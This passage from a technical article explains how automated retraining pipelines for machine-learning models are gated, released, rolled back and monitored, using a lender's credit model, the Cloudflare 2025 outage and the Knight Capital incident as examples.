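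The team's replacement, GATE, groups columns whose values tend to change together and raises an alert only when a whole group looks abnormal. It also compares each day with individual earlier days, so that an ordinary weekend does not look like a fault. The researchers tested it on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines. At a setting meant to catch 90% of the bad days, the share of alerts that were genuine averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

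Two months of data from one company is a small sample. The pipelines in it also failed often, on 17% to 59% of days depending on the pipeline and how serious a failure had to be to count. In a pipeline that rarely fails, a larger share of the alerts would be false.

### Fifty-two chances to be wrong

Suppose now that the data are sound and the accuracy gate uses a proper statistical test, with a 5% chance of passing a useless candidate. The lender's analysts used to run that risk twice a year. With a weekly pipeline, if all 52 candidates in a year are useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

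1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

and on average between two and three will pass. Real candidates are not independent, because each week's training data share most of their rows with the previous week's. This makes a year without any wrong pass more likely, but when wrong passes do occur they tend to come in runs.

The lender could lower the yearly risk to about 5% by demanding stronger evidence, with each weekly test run at an error rate of roughly 0.1% (0.05 divided by 52). Each test would then need about two and a half times as many loans to detect a real improvement 80% of the time.

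### Gradual decline through successive approvals

A team may not want to demand an improvement every week, because a version fitted to slightly newer data is often only as good as the last one. It can instead allow a small loss, called a non-inferiority margin. Say a candidate passes if its AUC is no more than 0.005 below that of the version it replaces. Few people would worry about such a loss in a single release. But if every version uses up the whole margin, the AUC after 12 releases is

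0.780 − 12 × 0.005 = 0.720

The gate compares each new version only with the one before it, so the lender's model reaches that point in less than three months without failing the test once. An analyst who compared the latest version with the one from three months earlier would see the fall.

The lender would also struggle to measure such a small loss. On one week's 6,000 loans, 300 of which default, an AUC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.016, three times the margin. Testing both versions on the same loans cancels much of this noise, but the gate would probably still need several weeks of loans to distinguish a loss of 0.005 from chance.

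Statisticians know the problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. A new drug can win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and the next drug by being not much worse than the new one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same could happen to medical software that a company updates under rules agreed in advance with the regulator.

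In their simulations, an update is acceptable if it is no more than 0.05 worse than the reference model on either of two measures and better on at least one. The measures are specificity and sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the condition whom the model correctly flags. Requiring an improvement on one measure doesn't prevent decline. In one simulation, each proposed model is 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the two measures swapping each time. Each update is acceptable, but both measures fall by 0.0125 every two updates.

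Feng and colleagues compared six policies and repeated each simulation 50 times. The table gives the sensitivity of the deployed models in three of the scenarios.

| Policy | What a candidate must show | Models slowly get worse (final) | Models improve, then fall and rise (final) | Same model, growing data (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The first version stays for good | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
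| Blind | Nothing | Uninformative | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version, within an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

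Reset works like the lender's gate. When the proposed models slowly got worse, performance under Reset fell about seven points on both measures over 200 rounds, with only about nine releases. Baseline prevented most of that loss. It failed in the second scenario, where the models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered, because the first version was by then too low a standard. In that scenario, Baseline approved about 42 replacements, with as many as six bad approvals expected in a span of 15 rounds.

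BAC stands for bad approval count. A bad approval is one where the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2. Each test spends part of this budget, so the error rates of the tests in a window have to satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₅ ≤ 0.2

If the policy divides the budget equally, each test runs at about 1.3%. When old tests leave the window, their share of the budget becomes available again. The program compares a candidate with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure.

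Under BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios), a version that proves better than the previous benchmark becomes the new benchmark, and the developer is allowed more bad approvals. Feng and colleagues chose to reward new benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could easily increase its number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

Both policies limited bio-creep, but they were slow to approve good updates. The scenario in the last column of the table is the closest to an ordinary pipeline, since the developer keeps fitting the same kind of model to more data. Blind did best there because most updates were improvements. BAC kept older versions in service for longer, although all the policies that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 0.95.

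The error guarantees also assume that the patient population and the data source stay constant. When the ranking of the models kept changing, BAC's average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating. This is a problem because organisations retrain models mainly to keep up with change.

### A fixed reference, an error budget and fresh test data

The simplest protection is to keep an old version as a fixed reference. Google Cloud's guide allows a comparison with a baseline model. The lender could use the version that scored 0.780 as that baseline and require every candidate to come within 0.005 of it when both are tested on the same recent loans. If the reference still scores 0.780, a candidate that scores 0.720 would fail the gate. But the reference also becomes less accurate as conditions change, so it gets easier to beat. The lender should therefore replace it whenever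 a later version is clearly better, as BABR does with its benchmarks.

An error budget limits the pipeline's total risk of approving a worse version. A team can still test a candidate every day, but it has to require stronger evidence for each one. The budget also gives engineers a reason not to submit candidates that hardly differ from the current version.

The third protection is fresh test data. Feng and colleagues' guarantees rely on testing each candidate only on cases collected after its developer proposed it. When outcomes are expensive to collect, a team may be tempted to reuse a test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that the developer may then learn features of the test set from repeated results and start to produce models that suit it. An automatic search over settings can do this without anyone intending it.

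One defence is to reveal less about each result by having the gate report only pass or fail. Ten tests can then produce at most 2^10, or 1,024, different sequences of results, and a statistician can allow for all of them. Exact scores would produce far more possibilities. The paper uses this idea to design tests that remain valid when a team reuses a small test set. The lender has plenty of new cases, since another 6,000 loans reach their outcomes every week, but they are fresh only in that no candidate has seen them, because the lender made those loans a year ago.

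None of these protections specifies how cautious a team should be when conditions are changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes letting the program learn this from results, approving updates quickly while conditions are stable and more slowly when performance keeps dropping. The program can also decline to predict, for a fixed penalty. For the lender, that would mean sending the application to a loan officer.

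With this option available, the average loss stays within a set margin of the penalty for declining, as long as conditions change gradually. But the method needs a representative sample of cases with known outcomes in every round. The lender has no such sample, because its outcomes arrive a year late and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### SIFT and its frozen test set

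SIFT (Self-Improving, Frozen-gate Training) is a document classifier from the software company FlowX.AI. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as safe to retrain every month without asking anyone. A cheap model sorts incoming pages, and a language model judges those the cheap model is unsure about. The language model's more confident answers become training data for the next version of the cheap model.

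That version must pass two checks before release. The first blocks it if its F1 score is lower than the current version's on any class the user has listed as critical, such as non-disclosure agreements in a legal office. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The second check blocks the new version if it does worse than the current one on a frozen test set, which never enters the training data. Neither check allows a margin, so measured performance on the frozen set cannot fall slightly with each release. If the user lists no critical classes, the first check lets every successfully trained version through.

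The evidence comes from a small experiment that used a simpler stand-in classifier and a public set of news articles, with "Business" as the critical class. The starting model had an F1 of 0.609 on that class. Two candidates trained with extra labels from language models reached about 0.69, and the gate passed both. For a third candidate, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 60% of the Business articles used to train it. Its F1 was 0.345, and the gate blocked it.

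The gate therefore made three correct decisions, none of them close. The experiment shows that the gate can stop a disastrous model, but reveals little about whether it would catch a drop of one or two points. The paper does describe a gate catching a two-point drop on non-disclosure agreements, but labels the example as illustrative. The researchers also did not test the frozen set while the incoming documents were changing, which is the situation they designed it for.

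A frozen set has drawbacks that take time to appear. If the current version scored well on it partly by luck, an equally good candidate will tend to fail and a lucky one will pass. The set also becomes outdated. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect worse performance on a new kind of document, and that an error shared by the language model and the frozen set would persist. An outdated set could be a serious problem for the lender, since loans from before a recession would favor models suited to the old economy.

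### Phorecaster 365 and the candidate that waits for approval

*Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) takes the opposite approach in its design for a system that forecasts medicine sales by product and region over the next 30 days. Retraining creates "a candidate, not an automatic replacement". The review compares the candidate with the current model and a simple fallback, and checks for worse forecasts in important products, regions or parts of the 30-day period. The system then records who approved the release and under what conditions.

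The paper offers no evidence that such a review catches faults. Its prototype used 10,950 invented daily sales records, covering six products in five regions for a year. No values were missing and every product sold every day, so the data could not test how the system handles a broken feed. The paper reports no live use and no trial of the review process, and it states that the work does not establish accuracy or practical benefit. It leaves the retraining frequency to each user, and at the lender's weekly pace the design would again require 52 approvals a year.

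### What gates cannot test

Every accuracy gate scores predictions against recorded outcomes, but these can be misleading, as in the sales forecasts. When a pharmacy runs out of a medicine, sales of that medicine fall even though patients still want it. A model that predicts those low sales perfectly will pass, and a planner who orders stock from its forecasts may leave the shelf empty again. Kazemzadeh and Naderi therefore want the system to mark days without stock and users to state whether they are forecasting sales or demand. A gate can check that the marks are present, but someone who knows the business has to choose between sales and demand.

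A gate also cannot detect whether a variable makes sense. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's early experiments, one input was a rolling summary of recent sales that included the day the model was supposed to predict. This kind of leak makes a model look more accurate in testing, so an accuracy gate would be more likely to pass it, but the advantage disappears in live use because the future figure does not exist yet. The developers had introduced the leak themselves, but they also identified it and excluded the affected results from their claims about accuracy.

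Unanticipated faults are the hardest to catch automatically, because someone has to imagine a fault before writing a test for it. General tests such as GATE help because they flag anything unusual instead of a particular error, but they still miss faults that leave the statistics unchanged. If the lender's software attached credit records to the wrong applicants, the share of applicants with a missed payment would stay at 10% and every column would look normal.

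A human reviewer might not catch these problems either. Shankar and colleagues describe a pipeline at Meta whose accuracy had dropped sharply, and for several days no one could find the cause. The model had more than 10,000 input variables, and most of them looked abnormal in at least one respect. The engineers found the cause after a program called GATE picked out the most abnormal group of variables. Many of the variables' names had to do with audio, which pointed to a fault in the sound. GATE could not interpret the names, so the diagnosis still required engineers, but they could not have read through 10,000 variables every few hours themselves.

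That is a single anecdote about people looking for a fault they already knew was there. A reviewer checking a routine release has no such warning, and JPMorgan's own model reviewers approved a faulty model. The factory operators' 23% rejection rate isn't conclusive either, since some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

An organisation could test its own reviewers by planting faults, as Răduță and colleagues did to test their gate. The lender might put the false missed payments into a few of the candidates its analysts examine, keep those candidates out of service, and count how many the analysts stop.

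## Releasing a new version and taking it back

The gates test a version on past cases, but some faults appear only with live ones. When people released models by hand, an engineer copied the new model into the live software and could watch what happened. An automated pipeline can release a version with nobody watching. It exposes the version to live cases a little at a time, compares measurements, and either continues or returns to the previous version.

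| Method | What it can reveal | How long it needs | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Missing or differently formatted live data, slow responses, disagreements between versions | Days to months, depending on the number of cases | Nobody directly, since the old version still makes the decisions |
| Canary release | Crashes and large changes once people and software use the predictions | Hours for crashes, weeks for moderate changes | The small share of cases it serves |
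| Staged expansion | Smaller changes, as cases accumulate | The sum of all the stages | A growing share, and finally everyone |
| Automatic rollback | Nothing new: it acts when a measurement crosses a limit | Minutes, once the measurement exists | Everyone the version served before the rollback |

### What a shadow run reveals

Hospitals call a shadow run a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto for a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery for a blockage. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back cases. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients without showing the predictions to the doctors treating them. On these patients the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed.

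The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that the ratio of left to right kidneys had changed. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before scoring them, the AUC rose to 0.85. An accuracy gate would have missed this fault because its test cases came from the original files. After retraining on both sets of patients, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

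A drop this large is probably unusual. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside a hospital's electronic records, ran silent trials of 12 models for laboratory tests. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records, possibly because some data in the hospital's warehouse were not available when the models made live predictions. The developers recommend basing the final decision to release a model on the silent trial's results.

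Shadow runs can take a long time where cases are few. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent test of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The test covered 1,052 admissions, or about 40 a week. If the hospital released a new version every week, it would have shadow data from only about 40 admissions for each version.

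In one week, the lender can score all 10,000 applications with both versions and compare the decisions for each applicant. Suppose the new version would reject 400 people whom the old one approves, and approve 100 whom the old one rejects. The lender then knows that the new version would have reduced approvals from 6,000 to 5,700. Because both versions scored the same applicants, there is no sampling error from comparing different groups. An analyst could also read 50 of the files on which the versions disagree in a day or two, which is probably a better use of the time than reading a page of metrics.

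But a shadow run does not show what happens when somebody uses the predictions. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical models, limits silent evaluation to matters such as missing data, delays and the number of alerts. Finding out whether the model improves decisions or patients' health requires a later study in which clinicians see its output. For the lender, a shadow run gives no repayment data on the 100 people whom only the new version would approve.

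A shadow run can also disturb the live service if the two versions share other systems. If each version ordered its own credit report, for example, every applicant might end up with two searches on file.

### The lender's canary

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guidance for engineers who run live services, shows how a canary limits the damage from a faulty release. If the release fails on 20% of the requests it handles but receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

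Suppose the lender's new version serves a random 5% of a week's applications, or 500 people, while the old version serves the rest. With a normal approval rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error for the canary is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 percentage points. If the new version has really cut approvals by 3 points, to 57%, the canary will usually miss it, with roughly a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. A full release would then turn away 300 more applicants every week.

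The canary needs about 2,200 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At 5% of the weekly total, collecting them takes more than four weeks, and the pipeline produces four newer versions in that time. Google points out that a team releasing daily cannot let one canary run for a week, and strongly advises against running several at once because their effects can mix. The lender could raise the canary's share to 30% and finish in a week, but that would expose 3,000 people to a version it is still testing.

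The lender learns even less about defaults from the canary. About 300 of the 500 applicants get a loan, and about 15 of those will default within 12 months, but at the end of the week the lender knows of none. Even a year later, an increase from 15 defaults to 21 could be due to chance.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes how a canary can quickly detect problems such as a fivefold increase in crashes. Spotify usually runs a canary for a few hours to a day and leaves finer comparisons to later stages. For the lender, a short canary could show that the new version returns no score for some applicants or takes too long to respond. Catching these faults would be enough to justify a canary, as long as nobody takes a pass as evidence that the new version predicts better.

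Google warns against replacing the old version and comparing this week with last week, because the two weeks may differ for other reasons. The lender also needs separate figures for each version, since a 3-point fall in the canary's approval rate lowers the overall rate by only 0.15 points. If the credit bureau sends bad data for everyone, both versions may get worse together and the comparison will look normal. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum share of failed requests, that apply however the other version performs.

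### Expanding in stages when outcomes arrive late

After the canary, a team typically raises the new version's share of traffic in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and 100%. Each step provides more cases, so the team can detect smaller differences between versions, but the outcomes of those cases do not arrive any sooner.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, designed a release procedure that waits for outcomes at every stage. The new version first serves 20% of cases. If it does well enough, it serves all of them while the old version continues to score them in the background. The time from a change in conditions to the end of a release is roughly

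(d + cases for retraining) + (d + first stage) + (d + second stage)

where d is the outcome delay. In the main experiments d was 800 cases and the whole cycle took about 6,390. For the lender, d is a year. It would wait a year for outcomes to retrain on and another year at each stage, so the release would take more than three years.

The procedure sets a time limit for each stage. If the outcomes have not arrived by then, the pipeline goes back to the old version and alerts a person. This is safer than releasing an untested model, but a lender that set the limit at a month would never release a new version, because loan outcomes take longer than that to arrive.

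Some checks on a new version don't require outcome data. If the new version gives every case the same answer, while the old version gives varied answers to the same cases, the new one is probably broken. Sadeghian and colleagues roll back when this happens and the two versions also disagree often. Disagreement alone would be a poor reason to roll back, because a correct new model should disagree with an outdated one after conditions change sharply.

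When the outcomes are known, the final test looks only at cases that exactly one of the versions got right:

z = (new right − old right) / √(new right + old right)

If the new version alone was right 55 times and the old version alone 45 times, z is 10/10, or 1, which is just enough for release. A new version that was no more accurate than the old one would pass this test about 16% of the time, so the standard is fairly loose.

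Sadeghian and colleagues compared their procedure with six alternatives on 13 streams of data. They expected it to do at least as well as simpler ones everywhere, but it did not. When a retraining was penalized no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary and rollback improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because the canary delayed useful updates. On a stream with corrupted inputs, designed to show the value of rollback, the procedure did roll back but still did worse than methods that only retrained. However, the scoring counted every wrong prediction equally, so it gave no extra weight to the rare, very harmful releases that a canary is mainly meant to catch.

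An algorithm can also choose the shares. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, tested multi-armed bandits, which divide cases among several options and favour those that have done best. On two datasets, the bandits matched or beat conventional ways of choosing which model to use, and they could roll back a weak model without human intervention. With a one-year delay in outcomes, though, a bandit would have to choose among the lender's current versions without results from any of them.

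### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A fault in an automated release can spread much faster than people can diagnose it. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, which websites use to decide which automated visitors to block. The model reads a file listing its input variables, or features. A program regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network.

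Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), published the same day, traces the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program built the file from a query for a list of columns, which didn't specify which of two internal databases to use. After the change, the query returned columns from both databases instead of one, so the list contained duplicates and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

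The software that handled traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When it read the larger file, it hit the limit and crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' websites saw error pages. The post-mortem gives the start of the failures as 11:20 in its main account and 11:28 in its timeline.

Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so the program produced a bad file only when its query ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, describes how a test of the same website might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45.

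This pattern misled the engineers, since an internal fault does not usually repair itself. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later. They first looked at a storage service that seemed slow, then suspected an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and this made an attack seem more likely.

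At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to an older version of the traffic software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger and were working to restore an earlier copy. They stopped the automatic creation and release of new files at 14:24, tested the old file, and sent it to the whole network. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

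The five-minute schedule allowed for about 35 new files between the automated detection at 11:31 and the stop at 14:24. Some website operators routed their traffic around Cloudflare before the repair, and ThousandEyes saw the first do so at about 11:48. This restored their service but removed Cloudflare's protection against bots.

A person could not have reviewed every file, since the program produced 288 a day. A simple automated check that compared the number of features in each file with the limit of 200 would have stopped the bad ones. The company had trusted the file because its own systems produced it, and one of its first remedies was to check such files as strictly as user input.

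### Crashes and plausible wrong scores

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one. The same file crashed the new proxy, which returned error pages. The old proxy kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away many human visitors. Websites on the old proxy that did not use the score were unaffected.

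In this outage the wrong scores did less harm than the crash, and moving services to older software was part of the temporary fix. In lending or medicine, wrong scores would usually be more dangerous than a crash. If a lender's software crashes, decisions stop, applicants complain, and staff know within minutes. The delay is harmful, but loan officers can work through the most urgent applications by hand. If the software instead gives an applicant a wrong score of zero, the software downstream will act on it as it would on any other score.

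Suppose a fault gives 500 of the lender's 10,000 weekly applicants a default risk of zero. The lender would normally approve 300 of them but now approves all 500. Its overall approval rate rises from 60% to 62%, which staff could mistake for the effect of slightly better applicants. If 15% of the extra 200 borrowers default, the fault adds 30 defaults to the usual 300 from each week's lending, and most of them take months to appear. A check on the distribution of scores might catch the 500 zeros, but it would be less likely to catch the fault if all 500 applicants received a plausible risk of 4%.

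If a model on a hospital ward scores every patient at zero, it sends no warnings, and the nurses see what they would see on a quiet night. A message that the model is unavailable would at least tell them to rely on their own checks. Software in such settings should show that a score is missing and never replace it with an ordinary-looking number.

### Why Cloudflare released so fast, and what it changed

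Cloudflare refreshed the file so often because attackers change their tactics quickly, and a bot model with old inputs would miss new kinds of bot. That is a better reason to send updates often than to send each one everywhere at once.

Cloudflare already released its software more carefully than its configuration, the settings that software reads while it runs. According to its December follow-up, *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If measurements went wrong at any stage, the system could roll the release back automatically. But configuration, including the feature file, reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December another configuration change, made to protect customers from a newly found security flaw, took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25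 minutes. Cloudflare conceded in the follow-up that near-instant release is "rarely necessary".

In a further report in 2026, Cloudflare describes the completed changes. Configuration for products that handle customer traffic now goes out in stages, with automatic rollback. If the software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, the bot system lets traffic through without its usual scoring. Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Staging need not be slow, as one Cloudflare service began more than 50 staged releases in a single week.

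Not all of these remedies suit a lender. Letting traffic through makes sense when the alternative is a website that nobody can reach, but if a lender approved every applicant during a fault, it would lose money, and if it rejected everyone, it would harm the applicants. Sending the applications to a loan officer is slower but safer. Keeping the last good version is a sensible default for the lender too, but if nobody is told that updates have stopped, the old version may stay in use for months while it becomes less accurate.

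Staged release also catches only the problems the team has chosen to measure. If Cloudflare's system monitored only error pages, it would stop the crash in the new proxy but miss the zero scores in the old one.

### What a rollback needs

To return to an earlier version, the organisation needs a complete copy of that version and a way to stop the pipeline from replacing it again. It also needs a person with the authority and access to act when the automatic rollback does not start.

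A complete copy of an old version includes more than the fitted model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a review of how data and AI have changed software development, points out that a team may also have to restore the definitions of the model's inputs and the code that prepares them. Suppose the lender's old version counted missed payments over 12 months and the new one counts them over 24. If the lender restores the old model but keeps the new count, the model will run without an error but treat a payment missed 18 months ago as if it were missed in the past year, overstating the applicant's risk.

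*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a faulty software release at a US stockbroking firm, though the system involved did not use machine learning. In July 2012 Knight installed new trading code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, and that function was still on the eighth server. When orders with the setting reached that server on 1 August, it began buying and selling shares without stopping.

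While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old function, and incoming orders still carried the setting that triggered it, so the old function began running there as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

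Installing the software in stages did not reveal the fault, probably because the trading programme that used the setting began only on 1 August. A staged release can reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during one of the stages. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened that day, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

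A rollback won't last unless the pipeline stops producing the bad version. Cloudflare's engineers stopped generating new files before restoring the old one, because another bad file could have replaced it within five minutes. The lender's pipeline is slower, but if the lender rolls back on Wednesday and the pipeline retrains on the same faulty data at the weekend, the bad version may return on Monday with a new version number.

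Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining after a rollback. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the block lasts until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit runs out. If the new version performed badly, the block is shorter, and the pipeline can lift it early when the old version's accuracy falls sharply. In a test they added after seeing earlier results, the pipeline was able to resume updating under these rules but not under a single fixed waiting period.

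Somebody must also be able to act when the automatic rules do not. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they tried to repair it while it went on trading. Cloudflare's engineers had the authority to act, but the company's security systems locked some of them out of the tools they needed, and only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since set up backup access for 18 important services and practised using it in April 2026 with more than 200 staff. The lender's equivalent would be a named person on duty who can stop the pipeline and restore last month's version without first calling a committee meeting.

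A rollback affects only future decisions. If a lender discovers after three weeks that a new version has been rejecting 3% of applicants by mistake, restoring the old version does nothing for the 900 people already rejected. To find them, the lender needs a record of which version scored each application and the inputs it used. It can then rescore those applications with the old version and write to the people it should have approved, though some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

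## Watching a model whose errors appear late

A careful release catches faults that appear within hours or weeks, but a loan model's most expensive fault, a wrong estimate of who will default, can take a year to appear. When analysts maintained the lender's model by hand, they wrote a periodic report on its accuracy and heard about other problems from colleagues. An automated pipeline instead calculates measurements and sends an alert when one crosses a limit, but the earliest measurements are the least informative about accuracy.

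### Signals in the order they arrive

The times in this table are rough ones for the lender, which releases a new version every week.

| Signal | When it arrives | Later versions by then | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | Minutes | None | Crashes, missing scores, slow responses | Wrong scores that look normal |
| Inputs | The same day | None | A broken data feed, a new kind of applicant | Whether the change affects repayment |
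| Distribution of scores | Days | None or one | A shift in predicted risk, whatever its cause | Whether the new scores are right |
| Users' overrides | Days to weeks | Up to four | Cases in which loan officers distrust the score | Whether the officer or the model is right |
| Early outcomes | One to three months | Four to 13 | Fraud, and loans that borrowers could never afford | Defaults that follow a later job loss or illness |
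| Final outcomes | 12 months | 52 | Whether predicted risks matched defaults | How the version now in service performs |

Early outcomes are a useful compromise. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), banks usually define default as three missed payments within 12 months, so the first defaults appear after about three months and the first missed payments after one. If 3% of the lender's borrowers normally miss their first payment, it expects 180 missed first payments from a week's 6,000 loans. A rise to 240 would be far outside normal variation, and the lender would see it within weeks. But early outcomes don't identify borrowers who run into trouble later, such as those who lose a job in the eighth month.

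Overrides and complaints depend on people noticing a problem. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, write that hospitals have long relied on complaints by default. Users can spot problems that no measure of accuracy covers, such as a prediction that no longer reaches staff at the right point in their work. But patients may be harmed before anyone complains, and users who have seen a model fail are slow to trust it again. The article recommends keeping complaints as a last resort, behind automatic monitoring and a team that looks out for planned changes. Such a team might learn in March that a software update in April will rename a field, which no statistical monitor could detect in advance.

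### The population stability index

Banks usually measure a change in scores with the population stability index, or PSI. The lender sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's current share with its share in a reference period, usually the one that supplied the data for building the model:

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Say that each of five bands held 20% of applicants in the reference period, and that applicants have since moved towards the riskier bands.

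| Band | Reference | Current | Difference | ln(current / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.135. None of them can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so movements in different bands cannot cancel out. The index also doesn't indicate the direction of the shift. If the shares had moved to 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, applicants would look safer instead of riskier, and the index would still be 0.135.

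By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and both thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave the thresholds in an example without tying them to a shift of any particular size or to chance variation between samples. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use them without reference to the rates of false and missed alarms. The thresholds also vary. The software company Minitab calls a value of 0.2 severe in its help page *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*.

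Chance produces larger index values in small samples. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bands minus one. For the lender's 10,000 weekly applications in five bands, the average index is about 4/10,000, or 0.0004. For 50 cases in ten bands, it is about 9/50, or 0.18, which by custom is already high enough to investigate.

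Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of different sizes. With no real change, 24% of samples with 50 cases in ten bands reached 0.25. With a real shift of 0.1, 55% of 50-case samples reached 0.25, but only 0.03% of 500-case samples did. Potgieter and colleagues count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little harsh because Lewis's rule calls for an investigation at 0.1, not a new model.

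Their alternative is to check whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank set in advance, such as 5 percentage points, with a limit that depends on the number of cases and bands. In the example above, the two outer bands moved by 10 points. A manager can more easily argue about whether 10 points is too much than about whether 0.135 is.

### A harmful change that leaves the index at zero

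Suppose the lender approves 6,000 borrowers each week, split evenly across five score bands with predicted default risks of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. The lender expects 12, 36, 60, 84 and 108 defaults, or 300 in all. Interest rates then rise, and borrowers in every band default 50% more often, bringing the total to 450. These borrowers look the same on their application forms as last year's, so each band still holds 20% of them. Every term in the sum is therefore zero, which makes the index zero too.

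du Pisanie and colleagues warn of something similar in models that predict whether people in arrears will pay. Such a model can appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. They also describe two inputs that shift in opposite directions, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it, so that the average prediction barely moves. The lender would notice this only by checking each input separately.

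The index can also rise when borrowers have not changed. In another of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, a model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new credit provider enters the market and looks up every potential customer's record for marketing, so each gains an enquiry and many now look riskier. An alert would be justified because the scores are now too high, but a real influx of risky applicants would also raise the index, so somebody has to find the cause. Pruitt (2010), an analyst at the card issuer PREMIER Bankcard, listed detecting data faults after program changes among the company's reasons for using the index. The index works well for that purpose if a person follows up.

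### Observed and expected defaults

Once outcomes are known, the lender can check calibration directly by dividing the observed number of defaults by the expected number. If the model predicted 300 defaults among one week's loans and 345 occurred, the ratio is 1.15. With a well-calibrated model, the ratio would fall between about 0.89 and 1.11 in 95% of weeks, so 1.15 suggests that the model underestimated the risk.

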